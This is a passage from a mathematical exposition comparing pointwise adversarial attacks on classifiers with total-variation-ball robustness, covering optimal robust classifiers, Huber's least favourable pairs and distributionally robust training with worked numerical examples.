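In the ten-record example with ε = 0.5, an attack can reach the risk R_ε(h) = 0.3 by moving only the records at −0.4 and 0.3. This puts the attacked distribution at TV distance 0.2 from the original, and the worst-case risk over the ball of radius 0.2 is also 0.3. With a radius of 0.1, the worst-case risk is 0.2, which misses one of the two new errors. With a radius of 0.4, it is 0.5, which is higher than any attacker with ε = 0.5 can achieve.

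The two risks are equal, but they are taken over very different sets of distributions. The TV ball of radius 0.2 also contains distributions in which the attacker has moved the records at 4 and 5 to −1,000 or changed their labels. These also raise the error to 0.3, but a pointwise attacker cannot make such changes. The match therefore applies only to the error rate of h and does not identify which inputs are at risk.

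With class-conditional TV balls, each class's ball contains the economical attack only if its radius is at least the fraction of that class that is vulnerable. In the example, this fraction is 0.2 for both classes, since one record of five is vulnerable in each. If all the vulnerable records belonged to one class, a common radius equal to the overall vulnerable mass could still give the right total, but that class's attacked distribution would lie outside its ball.

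For two classes, Bungert and Schmitt write adversarial training as minimizing the ordinary risk plus ε times a functional called "adversarial total variation", which is unrelated to TV distance. If the classifier outputs only 0 or 1, the added term is the vulnerable mass, apart from exceptions of probability zero. A pointwise attack thus adds a term that depends on the classifier, while a TV ball adds the constant δ, so the matching radius also depends on the classifier.

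Bungert and Schmitt also recall an earlier result that, as ε shrinks, the functional converges to the length of the decision boundary, weighted by the data density along it. For a smooth boundary and a small ε, the matching radius is therefore roughly ε times this weighted length. Suppose two equally common classes are normally distributed with means −1 and 1 and standard deviation 1, and h separates them at 0. The density at the boundary is 0.242, so for ε = 0.1 the estimate is 0.0242. The exact vulnerable mass is 0.0254, which raises the risk from 0.159 to 0.184.

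None of this makes R_ε(h) easier to compute. To find the matching radius, a developer must know how much correctly classified data the attack can cause to be misclassified, which is the hard part of evaluating a pointwise attack.

### An attack that moves everything and changes little

An attacker can also reach R_ε(h) by moving every input toward the boundary, whether or not the move causes an error. The resulting distribution can be far from P in TV distance even if h still classifies nearly everything correctly.

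Suppose the inputs of a class follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the attacker shifts all of them by ε. The old and new bell curves cross halfway between their centres. The event "x lies on the old centre's side of the crossing" contains exactly the inputs that are more likely under the old distribution, so it has the largest gap in probability. Write Φ for the probability that a standard normal variable is at most a given value. The event has probability Φ(ε/2σ) before the shift and 1 − Φ(ε/2σ) after it, which gives

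TV distance = 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1

(The formula returns in a later section, where the classifier itself adds normal noise to its inputs.)

Now take two equally common classes centred at −7 and 7, with σ = 1 and a decision boundary at 0. The attacker shifts both classes toward the boundary by ε. This moves each class by the same TV distance, so the joint distribution moves by that distance too.

| Shift ε | TV distance of the shifted data | Error rate after the shift |
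|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.383 | 0.000000001 |
| 2 | 0.683 | 0.0000003 |
| 4 | 0.954 | 0.0013 |
| 6 | 0.997 | 0.159 |

For ε = 4, a TV ball that contains the shifted distribution must have a radius of at least 0.954, so its worst-case risk is at least 0.954. The actual error rate is about one in 740. A ball of radius 0.0013 gives this rate correctly because it contains the distribution produced by moving only the inputs within 4 of the boundary. The shifted distribution lies far outside this smaller ball.

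The right radius therefore depends on what it is used for. A radius equal to the TV distance between the original data and the data after an observed attack always gives an upper bound on the error for that attacked data, but the bound may be hundreds of times too high. A ball can also give exactly the right risk for h without containing most of the distributions that a pointwise attacker can produce.

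### Two features, one radius

In the following example, no single TV radius is even roughly right for all classifiers, so a single radius is not adequate for comparing them. Each record has a label of −1 or 1 and two features. Feature 1 takes the values −1 and 1, and its sign agrees with the label 90% of the time. Feature 2 takes the values −0.1 and 0.1, and its sign agrees with the label 99% of the time. The attacker can change each feature by at most 0.2 (an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2).

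One classifier outputs the sign of feature 1. The attacker can reduce a value of 1 to 0.8 but cannot change its sign, so the classifier's risk stays at 0.10. The other outputs the sign of feature 2. The attacker can turn 0.1 into −0.1 or the reverse, so every correct prediction becomes an error and the risk rises from 0.01 to 1.

| Classifier | Ordinary risk | Vulnerable mass | Pointwise risk, ε = 0.2 | TV-robust risk, δ = 0.05 |
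|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of feature 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Sign of feature 2 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

The TV ball overstates the risk of the classifier that the attack cannot affect, greatly understates the risk of the one that the attack defeats, and ranks the two in the wrong order.

Changing δ does not help, because a TV ball never reverses the order of the ordinary risks. The feature-2 classifier has the lower worst-case risk until both worst-case risks reach 1 at δ = 0.99. Class-conditional balls give the same numbers if the agreement rates are the same in both classes. The restricted TV ball also gives the same numbers, because both classifiers already make some errors that the attacker can reweight.

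The pointwise ranking depends on ε. When ε is below 0.1, the attacker cannot change the sign of either feature, and the feature-2 classifier is better under both kinds of attack. Between 0.1 and 1, the attacker can flip the sign of feature 2 but not feature 1. Above 1, both classifiers have a risk of 1. In the first range, a TV ball agrees with the pointwise ranking only because both classifiers have zero vulnerable mass.

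The same thing happens in a model that Tao and colleagues use, which has many weak features and normal noise, so it doesn't depend on the example having only two features with no noise in their sizes. In their model, the label is −1 or 1 with equal probability. One strong feature is centred at the label and each weak feature at η times the label, all with independent normal noise. Suppose η = 0.01, the noise level is σ = 1, there are 10,000 weak features, and the attacker can change every feature by up to 0.02.

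The most accurate classifier takes the sign of a weighted sum, with weight 1 on the strong feature and 0.01 on each weak one. For a record with label 1, this sum has mean 2 and standard deviation 1.41, so the ordinary risk is 0.079. The attacker can lower the sum by 0.02 × (1 + 10,000 × 0.01) = 2.02, slightly more than its mean, which raises the risk to 0.506. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has an ordinary risk of 0.159, and the attacker can raise it only to 0.164. The matching TV radii are 0.427 for the first classifier and 0.005 for the second.

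In this model, the TV distance also grows with the number of features moved. Moving each of 10,001 features by 0.02 shifts the distribution of each class by a Euclidean distance of 2. The formula for shifted normal distributions, with this distance in place of ε, gives a TV distance of 0.68. If only one feature moved by 0.02, the TV distance would be 0.008. A tiny budget per feature can therefore allow a large change in distribution, but whether that change causes errors depends on how the classifier combines the features.

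### Exact conditions for one classifier

If E is non-empty, comparing min(1, R(h) + δ) with R(h) + V_ε(h) settles every case for a fixed classifier and the unrestricted joint ball:

| Radius | TV-robust risk compared with R_ε(h) |
|---|---|
| δ < V_ε(h) | too low by V_ε(h) − δ |
| δ = V_ε(h) | equal |
| δ > V_ε(h) | too high by δ − V_ε(h), or by 1 − R_ε(h) if that is smaller |

The TV ball gives an upper bound exactly when δ ≥ V_ε(h). The bound holds with equality at δ = V_ε(h), and also at every larger radius if the pointwise attacker can already make h misclassify every input.

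For a restricted TV ball, the table holds as long as R(h) > 0. If feature 2 agreed with the label in every training record, the classifier that uses it would have a restricted TV-robust risk of 0 even for δ = 1, but an attacker with ε = 0.2 could make it wrong on every record.

If h has a lower ordinary risk than g, the pointwise attack preserves this order exactly when

V_ε(h) − V_ε(g) < R(g) − R(h)

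In the two-feature example, the left side is 0.99 and the right side is 0.09. A developer who compares models by ordinary or TV-robust risk assumes that the models' vulnerable masses differ by less than their accuracies do.

### A radius for a whole model class

To bound the pointwise risk of every classifier in a class, δ must be at least the largest V_ε(h) in the class (or the least upper bound, if no classifier attains it). For the two classifiers above, the largest value is 0.99, and setting δ = 0.99 gives both a TV-robust risk of 1.

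Even a simple set of classifiers can require a large radius. An example is the set of all classifiers that predict 1 above some threshold and 0 below it, applied to the same two normal classes centred at −7 and 7, with ε = 4. The vulnerable mass is 0.0013 for a threshold of 0, but 0.477 for a threshold of −5, because nearly all of the class centred at −7 lies between −9 and −5. A radius valid for all thresholds must therefore be at least 0.477, about 350 times the radius needed for a threshold of 0.

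Excluding inaccurate classifiers has a limited effect, because the largest vulnerable mass is still 0.34 among thresholds that misclassify at most one record in 10,000. For example, almost all the data lie on the correct side of the threshold at −3.46, but about two thirds of one class lie within 4 of it.

If the class contains every possible classifier, no useful radius remains. Let R* be the lowest ordinary risk that any classifier can achieve, and suppose the inputs have a density. We can take a classifier whose risk is at or near R* and make it predict 0 on some thin stripes and 1 on others, spaced so that every ball of radius ε contains some of each. Thin enough stripes have almost no probability, so the ordinary risk barely changes. But the attacker can move any input to a wrong prediction, so the pointwise risk is 1 and the vulnerable mass is as close to 1 − R* as we like.

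A radius valid for every classifier must therefore be at least 1 − R*. Since no classifier has an ordinary risk below R*, the TV-robust risk at that radius is

min(1, R(h) + 1 − R*) = 1

for every h. The bound is correct, but it is the same for a classifier that no attacker can affect as for one that fails at the slightest change. This holds for any ε above zero, however small. A TV radius can give a useful bound on a pointwise attack only if something limits how much data the classifiers in question leave near their decision boundaries.

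## Which classifier is best against each attacker?

A developer who expects an attack can choose the classifier with that attack in mind. With two classes, the choice is a game. The learner picks a decision region A, the set of inputs on which the classifier predicts 1. The attacker picks two input distributions, Q₀ from a ball around P₀ and Q₁ from a ball around P₁, while the class proportions π₀ and π₁ stay fixed. The learner wants a low error rate and the attacker a high one:

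π₀ · Q₀(A) + π₁ · Q₁(not A)

The first term is the mass of class 0 that lands where the classifier predicts 1, and the second is the mass of class 1 that lands where it predicts 0.

Without an attacker, the best choice is the Bayes classifier, which predicts whichever class has the larger value of π_y · p_y(x), where p_y is the density of P_y. Its risk R* is the Bayes error. For equally common classes,

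R* = ½[1 − TV(P₀, P₁)]

because the two densities overlap in a mass of 1 − TV(P₀, P₁), and at each input the Bayes classifier gets only the smaller density wrong.

### Pairs that no classifier can separate

If two records of opposite classes are at most 2ε apart, a pointwise attacker can make any classifier misclassify at least one of them. The attacker can move either record to the midpoint, where the classifier's single prediction is wrong for one of the two.

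The ten-record example contains two such pairs for ε = 0.5. The attacker can move the records at −0.4 and 0.3 to −0.05, and the records at 1 and 2 to 1.5. The attacker can therefore make any classifier misclassify at least one record in each pair, so every classifier has a pointwise adversarial risk of at least 0.2. The original classifier, with threshold 0, has a risk of 0.3. Raising the threshold to 1.5 lowers the risk to 0.2, the lowest possible.

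For general distributions, a coupling of P₀ and P₁ does the pairing. Define

D_ε(P₀, P₁) = the least probability, over all couplings, that the paired inputs are more than 2ε apart

This is a transport cost that charges 1 for a pair farther apart than 2ε and nothing for any other pair. If the classes are equally common, the argument about midpoints shows that every classifier has a risk of at least ½[1 − D_ε(P₀, P₁)]. Pydi and Jog prove in their 2019 paper that the bound is exact:

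lowest pointwise adversarial risk = ½[1 − D_ε(P₀, P₁)]

In the ten-record example, the best coupling leaves three of the five pairs too far apart, so D_0.5 = 0.6 and the lowest risk is 0.2.

At ε = 0, a pair adds nothing to D_0 only if its two inputs are identical. D_0 is therefore the TV distance, and the formula becomes the one for the Bayes error. TV distance thus appears in the theory of pointwise attacks as a measure of how well the data separate the classes. A large TV distance between P₀ and P₁ helps the learner, unlike a large TV radius, which helps the attacker.

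For positive ε, D_ε is no longer a distance. In an example from Pydi and Jog, three point masses sit at 0, 2ε and 4ε. D_ε is 0 between the first and second and between the second and third, but 1 between the first and third. They also show that D_ε(P₀, P₁) = 0 exactly when the W∞ distance between the classes is at most 2ε. The lowest risk is then ½, which a classifier can achieve by ignoring its input.

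The same paper applies the formula to four image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR10, and finds positive values. A positive value means that even a classifier fitted only to the training images must misclassify some of them under attack.

### Strassen's theorem and the best decision region

The pairing argument shows what no classifier can beat. To find a classifier that reaches the bound, Pydi and Jog use Strassen's theorem, which describes D_ε without couplings:

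D_ε(P₀, P₁) = the least upper bound of P₁(B) − P₀(B^2ε) over all closed sets B

Here B^2ε is B expanded by 2ε. Records of class 1 in B can form close pairs only with records of class 0 in B^2ε. If B^2ε contains too little class 0 mass, some of the class 1 mass in B has no close partner, so the right side cannot exceed the left. By Strassen's theorem, such shortages account for all the mass that the best coupling leaves without a close partner. At ε = 0, the theorem reduces to the equality between the two definitions of TV distance.

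Suppose a set B attains the largest shortage, and let the classifier predict 1 on every input within ε of B. The attacker cannot turn a class 1 record in B into an error, since a move of at most ε keeps it in the decision region. A record of class 0 can reach the region only if it starts in B^2ε. The risk is therefore at most

½[1 − P₁(B) + P₀(B^2ε)] = ½[1 − D_ε(P₀, P₁)]

In the ten-record example, B consists of the points 3, 4 and 5, which carry 60% of class 1 and have no class 0 record within a distance of 1. The classifier that predicts 1 between 2.5 and 5.5 and the one with a threshold at 1.5 both have a pointwise risk of 0.2. The first has a higher ordinary risk, because without an attack it misclassifies the records at 0.3 and 2, while the second misclassifies only the one at 0.3. Frank (2024) notes in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* that classifiers with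 the same optimal pointwise risk can differ in accuracy, and that choosing carefully among them could reduce the accuracy lost in exchange for robustness.

If one class is more common, the learner's lowest risk is similarly the largest amount of mass from the rarer class that a plan can pair with an equal amount from the other class at distances of at most 2ε. Pydi and Jog prove this in their 2022 paper by extending Strassen's theorem to distributions of unequal total mass.

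### Does it matter who moves first?

The attacker sees the classifier before choosing Q₀ and Q₁, which seems to be an advantage. If the attacker had to choose first, the learner's best reply would be the Bayes classifier for the attacked classes. When the classes are equally common, the risk of that classifier is ½[1 − TV(Q₀, Q₁)], so the attacker should pick the allowed Q₀ and Q₁ that are closest in TV distance.

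Pydi and Jog show that the shortest TV distance between the two W∞ balls of radius ε equals D_ε(P₀, P₁) if every two inputs have a midpoint. The attacker thus does equally well moving first or second. In Euclidean space, both players also have optimal choices, and these form an equilibrium in which neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. In more general spaces with midpoints, the order of moves still doesn't matter, but there may be no best decision region, only regions that come arbitrarily close to the best value. They contrast this with an earlier result that an equilibrium need not exist in a different game, where the attacker is penalized for moving inputs instead of facing a fixed limit.

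Frank gives two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for an equilibrium. The attacked distributions must do as much damage to the classifier as any pointwise attack can, and the classifier must be a Bayes classifier for the attacked distributions.

### Where a pointwise attacker moves the boundary

Consider a threshold a on the line, with prediction 0 to its left and 1 to its right. The attacker can cause an error on any class 1 record below a + ε and on any class 0 record above a − ε. Moving the threshold slightly to the right exposes class 1 records near a + ε and protects class 0 records near a − ε. At the best threshold these effects balance:

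π₁ · p₁(a + ε) = π₀ · p₀(a − ε)

Frank proves this condition for continuous densities, after removing irregularities that do not affect the risk. When ε = 0, the condition means that the Bayes boundary lies where the two weighted densities are equal.

For two equally common normal classes with means −1 and 1 and standard deviation 1, the best threshold stays at 0 for every ε below 1, although the lowest risk rises from 0.159 at ε = 0 to 0.309 at ε = 0.5. For ε ≥ 1, the attacker can make the two classes identical, so the lowest risk is ½.

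Suppose both classes have mean 0, but one has standard deviation 1 and the other has standard deviation 2. The Bayes classifier predicts the wider class for inputs more than 1.36 from zero. With ε = 0.2, the formula that Pydi and Jog derive in their 2019 paper puts the best boundaries at ±1.72, a shift of 0.36, which is more than the attacker can move any input. The best boundaries therefore don't always lie within ε of the Bayes boundaries, although Frank finds that they frequently do and proves it for some families of distributions.

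### The best classifier against a TV attacker

Because a joint ball preserves the ranking of classifiers, the Bayes classifier stays optimal there, with a risk of min(1, R* + δ). (If R* + δ exceeds ½, a learner who may randomize does better by tossing a coin, since a random guess is wrong half the time under any distribution.)

Class-conditional balls require a closer look because of classifiers that always give the same answer. Take first a classifier that gives each answer for some input, and let R₀ and R₁ be its error rates within the two classes. By the formula derived earlier, its worst-case risk is

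π₀ · min(1, R₀ + δ) + π₁ · min(1, R₁ + δ)

If neither error rate reaches 1, the sum is R(h) + δ, which is at least R* + δ. If the error rate of class 0 reaches 1, the sum is at least π₀, and if that of class 1 does, at least π₁. The constant classifiers keep their ordinary risks, π₀ for always predicting 1 and π₁ for always predicting 0. No classifier can therefore get below the smallest of π₀, π₁ and R* + δ. The worst-case risk of the Bayes classifier is at most R* + δ, so one of these three classifiers always reaches the bound:

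lowest worst-case risk over class-conditional TV balls = min(π₀, π₁, R* + δ)

The attacker can also force this value by moving first. Where the Bayes classifier predicts 0, class 0 outweighs class 1 by a total of π₀ − R*. The attacker moves a fraction δ of class 0 from this surplus to where the Bayes classifier predicts 1, and moves a fraction δ of class 1 the other way. Each unit of probability moved adds one unit to the overlap between the classes, so the Bayes error rises from R* to R* + δ. Once the surplus of one class runs out, the Bayes error equals that class's share of the data and cannot rise further.

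Moving the decision boundary does not help against the TV attacker unless δ is large enough for a constant classifier to do best. The result depends on the data only through R* and the class proportions.

### An example with unequal classes

Suppose 80% of cases are positive and 20% are negative. Within each class, inputs are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The mean is 1 for positive cases and −1 for negative cases.

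The ratio of the positive density to the negative density at x is e^(2x). The Bayes classifier predicts "positive" when 0.8 · e^(2x) > 0.2, so its threshold is −½ log 4 = −0.693. It misclassifies 37.9% of the negatives and 4.5% of the positives, which gives a risk of 0.112.

Against a pointwise attacker with ε < 1, the boundary condition gives

a = −log 4 / (2(1 − ε))

For ε = 0.5, the best threshold is −1.386. By Frank's two conditions, it is also the best of all classifiers, including those with several boundaries. The attacker can shift the negatives right by 0.5 and the positives left by 0.5. For any threshold, this shift causes every error that a pointwise attack can cause. The shifted classes have means −0.5 and 0.5, and their Bayes classifier also has its threshold at −1.386. The attack brings the classes closer together, so the input is weaker evidence and the 4-to-1 odds in favour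 of "positive" count for more.

| Classifier | No attack | Pointwise, ε = 0.5 | Class-conditional TV, δ = 0.05 | Class-conditional TV, δ = 0.10 | Joint TV, δ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold −0.693 | 0.112 | 0.208 | 0.162 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
| Threshold −1.386 | 0.137 | 0.186 | 0.187 | 0.237 | 0.237 |
| Always "positive" | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.300 |

Under the pointwise attack, the Bayes classifier does worse than one that ignores its input. Moving the threshold to −1.386 lowers the risk under this attack to 0.186 but raises the ordinary risk.

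With class-conditional TV balls, the best threshold is −0.693 at δ = 0.05, but always predicting "positive" is best at δ = 0.10. The switch happens at δ = 0.2 − 0.112 = 0.088, and the threshold does not shift before then. With a joint ball, the Bayes classifier remains best, because relabelling also raises the constant classifier's risk. Someone who planned for a TV attack would therefore never choose −1.386, the best threshold against the pointwise attacker.

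### Least favourable pairs and clipping

Huber's work on robust tests gives another explanation for the jump to a constant answer. The likelihood ratio l(x) = p₁(x)/p₀(x) measures how strongly an input x indicates class 1. Huber found that the best response to a TV attacker is to clip this ratio, replacing any value above an upper limit c″ with c″ and any value below a lower limit c′ with c′.

The clipped ratio is the likelihood ratio of a least favourable pair, the two distributions, one from each ball, that are hardest to tell apart. Vallinayagam and colleagues give their densities for two balls of equal radius δ. Where l lies between the clips, the densities stay as they are. Where l > c″, they become

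q₀ = (p₀ + p₁)/(1 + c″) and q₁ = c″ · (p₀ + p₁)/(1 + c″)

and where l < c′ the same formulas hold with c′ in place of c″. The attacker takes the fraction δ of class 0 from inputs that point clearly to class 0 and places it on inputs that point clearly to class 1. Class 1 moves by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the sum of the two densities stays the same at every input. Let H be the region where l > c″ and L the region where l < c′. The clips follow from the requirement that exactly δ moves:

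[P₁(H) − c″ · P₀(H)]/(1 + c″) = δ and [c′ · P₀(L) − P₁(L)]/(1 + c′) = δ

For the normal classes at −1 and 1, δ = 0.05 gives clips of 0.161 and 6.22, so no input can count for more than 6.22 to 1 in favour of either class. At δ = 0.10 the limit is 3.59 to 1. In the example with 80% positives, an input must favour "negative" by more than 4 to 1 to outweigh the class proportions. Some inputs do at δ = 0.05, but none can at δ = 0.10, so the learner always predicts "positive". The limit falls to 4 to 1 at δ = 0.088, the same radius that the comparison of risks gave.

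If the classes are equally common, the learner only has to check whether l is above or below 1. Clipping never moves a ratio across 1, so a single decision stays the same.

Gül derives the pair for balls of unequal radii. Gül also states that the two clips are reciprocals when the radii are equal, as in the normal example. That holds if the classes are mirror images, but not in general. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.5 under class 0 and 0.9 under class 1, and δ = 0.1. The attacker moves these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.8. The ratio is then 1.33 for heads and 0.5 for tails, and their product is 0.67, whereas reciprocals would multiply to 1.

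Xie, Gao and Xie (2021) observe in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* that the least favourable distributions are the two closest in TV distance, as in the game against a pointwise attacker. They also point out a practical weakness of Huber's approach when the balls surround two finite samples with no input in common. The likelihood ratio is then zero or infinite at every training record and undefined everywhere else, so Huber's formulas (in the version for contaminated data) give a pair of distributions that gives no useful information about new inputs. They instead use Wasserstein balls of finite order and find the pair by solving a finite convex program.

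### Why clipping matters with several samples

Clipping matters more when the learner sees several inputs and knows they all share a class. The usual test multiplies their likelihood ratios. Saha and Ramdas (2024) explain in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* that a single factor close to zero or infinity can ruin the product.

Suppose nine readings equal 1 and the attacker has replaced the tenth with −20. For the normal classes at −1 and 1, each reading of 1 favours class 1 by e² = 7.4 to 1, but the tenth favours class 0 by e⁴⁰ to 1. The product of the ten ratios favours class 0 by more than 3 billion to 1. The clips for δ = 0.05 limit each reading's ratio to 6.22 to 1 in favour of either class. The tenth reading then cancels one of the other nine, and the product favours class 1 by about 2 million to 1.

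Huber's pair remains optimal for any number of samples. For any t between the clips, the event l(x) ≥ t has probability at most P₀(l ≥ t) + δ under every distribution in the ball around P₀, and the least favourable distribution reaches this limit for all such t at once. Each clipped ratio therefore tends to mislead the learner at least as much under the least favourable pair as under any other pair, and adding the logarithms of independent ratios preserves this order. The simpler attack from the previous derivation, which moves mass out of the surplus without regard to how strongly each input favours its class, need not have this property. It is as harmful as Huber's for one decision but may be less harmful over several samples.

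The number of samples that the learner needs can depend very sharply on δ. Vallinayagam and colleagues define sample complexity as the smallest number of samples for which some test's two worst-case error probabilities add up to at most 0.1. When a least favourable pair exists, this number is, up to a constant factor, the reciprocal of the pair's squared Hellinger distance, which is the sum of (√q₀ − √q₁)² over all outcomes. Their example has three outcomes and a small number η:

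| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under one class | ½ − 10η | ½ + 8η | 2η |
| Probability under the other | ½ | ½ | 0 |

Without an attacker, the third outcome is rare but identifies the class. An attacker with TV radius η can give it probability η under both classes, which makes it useless as evidence. The learner then has to rely on slight differences in the first two outcomes and needs on the order of 1/η² samples. With a slightly smaller radius, the third outcome still carries some information, and because it is so rare, even a small difference in its probability between the classes helps a great deal. For η = 0.000001, reducing the radius by 10% cuts the required number of samples by a factor of about 150. But the value R* + δ for a single decision changes by no more than δ does.

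The paper also bounds the size of such jumps. If δ is at most a quarter of the TV distance between the classes, the sample complexity is between order 1/TV and order 1/TV², so a jump is at most quadratic. Changing δ by a small multiple of δ² changes the sample complexity by at most a constant factor.

Overestimating δ means more samples are needed, but underestimating it can be worse. Vallinayagam and colleagues construct classes for which a clipped test designed for a slightly smaller radius becomes no better than guessing as the number of samples grows, with its two error probabilities adding up to nearly 1. This happens because the attacker has a small advantage on every sample and the test adds these advantages up.

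The exact type of attack matters less. Up to constant factors, learning against a TV attacker with radius δ requires no more samples than learning against Huber's contamination attacker with 2δ, and 2 is provably the smallest multiplier for which this holds. Seeing the whole dataset before altering it helps an attacker no more than a slight increase in δ would.

### The property behind both theories

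The best responses to the two attackers look very different, but the same mathematical property lies behind both. For a ball of distributions, let v(B) be the largest probability that any member gives to the event B. For a TV ball, v(B) = min(1, P(B) + δ) if B is non-empty. For a W∞ ball, v(B) = P(B^ε). The function v is 2-alternating if, for all events B and C,

v(B ∪ C) + v(B ∩ C) ≤ v(B) + v(C)

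An ordinary probability satisfies this with equality, because both sides count the overlap of B and C the same number of times.

For the W∞ ball, expanding B ∪ C gives B^ε ∪ C^ε, and expanding B ∩ C gives a set inside B^ε ∩ C^ε. The left side is therefore at most P(B^ε ∪ C^ε) + P(B^ε ∩ C^ε), which equals P(B^ε) + P(C^ε). For the TV ball, if B and C overlap and no value reaches 1, each side contains δ twice and the sides are equal. If B and C do not overlap, the left side contains δ only once, because v of the empty set is zero.

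Huber and Strassen proved that, under some technical conditions, two balls with this property always have a least favourable pair that works for every threshold on the likelihood ratio. In the normal example, one attack can be the worst for many thresholds at once. Shifting all negatives right by ε raises the probability that x ≥ t as much as a W∞ ball allows, for every t. Moving a fraction δ of the negatives from the far left to the far right does the same in a TV ball, for every t between the two ends.

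Pydi and Jog use this property to prove that the pointwise game in Euclidean space has an equilibrium. The property was already known to hold for TV balls and for Lévy–Prokhorov balls, which let the attacker move all the mass a short distance and a fraction of it any distance. Other balls can lack such a pair. Gül cites work showing this for balls based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For these balls, the attack that most damages one decision may not be the worst when the learner combines several samples.

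## Does training against a total-variation ball make a classifier more robust?

Training against a TV ball minimizes the worst-case value of a surrogate loss, such as cross-entropy, over the distributions in the ball. Because this loss depends on the classifier's confidence as well as on whether its predictions are correct, training can reduce the worst-case loss without changing any predictions, or even while the worst-case error rises.

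### The worst-case loss over a TV ball

For any loss with a largest possible value,

worst expected loss = (1 − δ) × (average loss over the worst 1 − δ fraction of P) + δ × (largest possible loss)

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over a stated worst fraction of cases. The attacker moves the δ of probability mass with the lowest loss to where the loss is highest.

Suppose five records of equal weight have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.0, and no loss can exceed 2.0. The average loss is 0.60. With δ = 0.2, the attacker changes the record with loss 0.1 into a second copy of the one with loss 2.0. The other four records have an average loss of 0.725, so the worst-case expected loss is 0.8 × 0.725 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.98.

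To see that no attack does more damage, take any Q within TV distance δ of P. The two distributions share at least 1 − δ of their mass. Set aside exactly 1 − δ of this shared mass. It is a part of P, so it contributes no more loss than the part of P of that size with the highest losses. The remaining δ of Q contributes at most δ times the largest loss. The attack described above reaches both limits. Kuhn and colleagues prove the formula by a different route, through duality. (Their verbal description has the attacker shift the outcomes with high loss, but their proof shifts those with low loss.)

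With the 0-1 loss, the first term is the smaller of R(h) and 1 − δ, and the second is δ, so their sum is min(1, R(h) + δ), as before.

*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) separates the attack into deletion and addition. An attacker who can only delete the easiest fifth of the data raises the average loss in the example to 0.725. An attacker who can only add new data, up to a fifth of the resulting mixture, raises it to 0.88, as in Huber's contamination model. The TV attacker can do both, which raises it to 0.98.

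For a small radius, the worst case equals the earlier bound of Charalambous and colleagues. In the example, the largest and smallest losses differ by 1.9, so the worst case is again 0.60 + 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.98. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that the added term measures the spread of the losses. A small chi-squared ball instead adds a multiple of their standard deviation, which depends on every record.

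### Computing it for a finite dataset

De Bock's procedure, described earlier, requires only sorting the records by loss. With δ = 0.3, it moves all the weight of the easiest record in the example, and half the weight of the next easiest, to the hardest. The five records end up with weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, and the worst-case expected loss is 1.16.

A training algorithm can repeat this reweighting after every update and use the reweighted loss for its next step. With 1,000 records and δ = 0.05, the 50 easiest records get zero weight, the hardest counts 51 times, and the other 949 keep their ordinary weight. Training on CVaR with the same δ would also drop the 50 easiest records, but it would spread their weight evenly over the other 950, so each would count about 1.05 times.

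The procedure adds weight only to an existing record, so it solves the problem for the restricted TV ball. Kuhn and colleagues give the corresponding formula, which replaces the largest possible loss with the largest loss that occurs under P.

### Losses without a maximum

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. It has no upper bound, since that probability can be arbitrarily close to zero.

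A linear classifier scores an input x as w·x plus a constant. If inputs are unbounded and w is not zero, the attacker can make the loss arbitrarily large by choosing an input far enough on the wrong side of the boundary. The worst expected loss is then infinite for every δ above zero. A classifier with w = 0 ignores its input and has a finite worst case, so exact training against the unrestricted ball would select it.

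Chen and colleagues note that the same problem affects every ambiguity set that includes Huber contamination. They solve it by confining the attacker to a bounded region that holds most of the data. They use one part of the sample to choose the region's shape, such as an ellipsoid, and another part to make it large enough to contain a stated share of the distribution with a stated confidence. The training objective is then (1 − δ) times the mean loss within the region plus δ times the largest loss within it. A separate bound covers data outside the region.

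Pixel values have fixed limits, so an image classifier may have a finite largest loss. But to find that loss, a developer has to search over all possible images, including ones unlike any in the training set.

### A lower loss with the same errors

Suppose a binary classifier is right on 95% of the data and gives its predicted label the same probability, its confidence, on every input. Changing the confidence changes the loss but not the predictions. For δ = 0.05:

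| Confidence | Mean cross-entropy | Worst-case cross-entropy | Error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.346 | 0.692 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.346 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.215 | 0.325 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Ordinary training favours a confidence of 0.95, the accuracy on P, while training against the TV ball favours 0.90, the accuracy after the worst attack. The worst-case loss falls by more than half from the first row to the last, but the attacker can cause exactly as many errors.

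### What happens with a fully flexible model

Hu and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that this pattern holds for many f-divergences. They assume that the model can represent any function and is trained on the true distribution P. The surrogate loss must be classification-calibrated, meaning that ordinary training with it yields the Bayes classifier. It must also satisfy a symmetry condition, as the logistic, hinge and cross-entropy losses do. Under these assumptions, at least one minimizer of the worst-case loss over the f-divergence ball makes the same predictions as the Bayes classifier for P. Any other minimizer can differ from the Bayes classifier only on inputs to which the worst-case distribution gives no weight.

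The theorem requires f to be differentiable, which rules out TV distance, because f(r) = |r − 1|/2 has a corner at r = 1. For two classes and cross-entropy, however, the best solution against the joint TV ball can be found directly. Let η(x) be the probability of the likelier label at x. The learner starts from the Bayes classifier's confidence, η(x), and caps it at a level c. The attacker relabels records where η(x) exceeds c, until the likelier label has probability exactly c there. The budget determines the cap:

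average over inputs of max(0, η(x) − c) = δ

Neither the learner nor the attacker can improve on this. The learner's confidence at each input matches the label probabilities after the attack, which minimizes cross-entropy. The attacker moves probability mass from correct labels at capped inputs, where the loss is lowest, to wrong labels at the same inputs, where it is highest.

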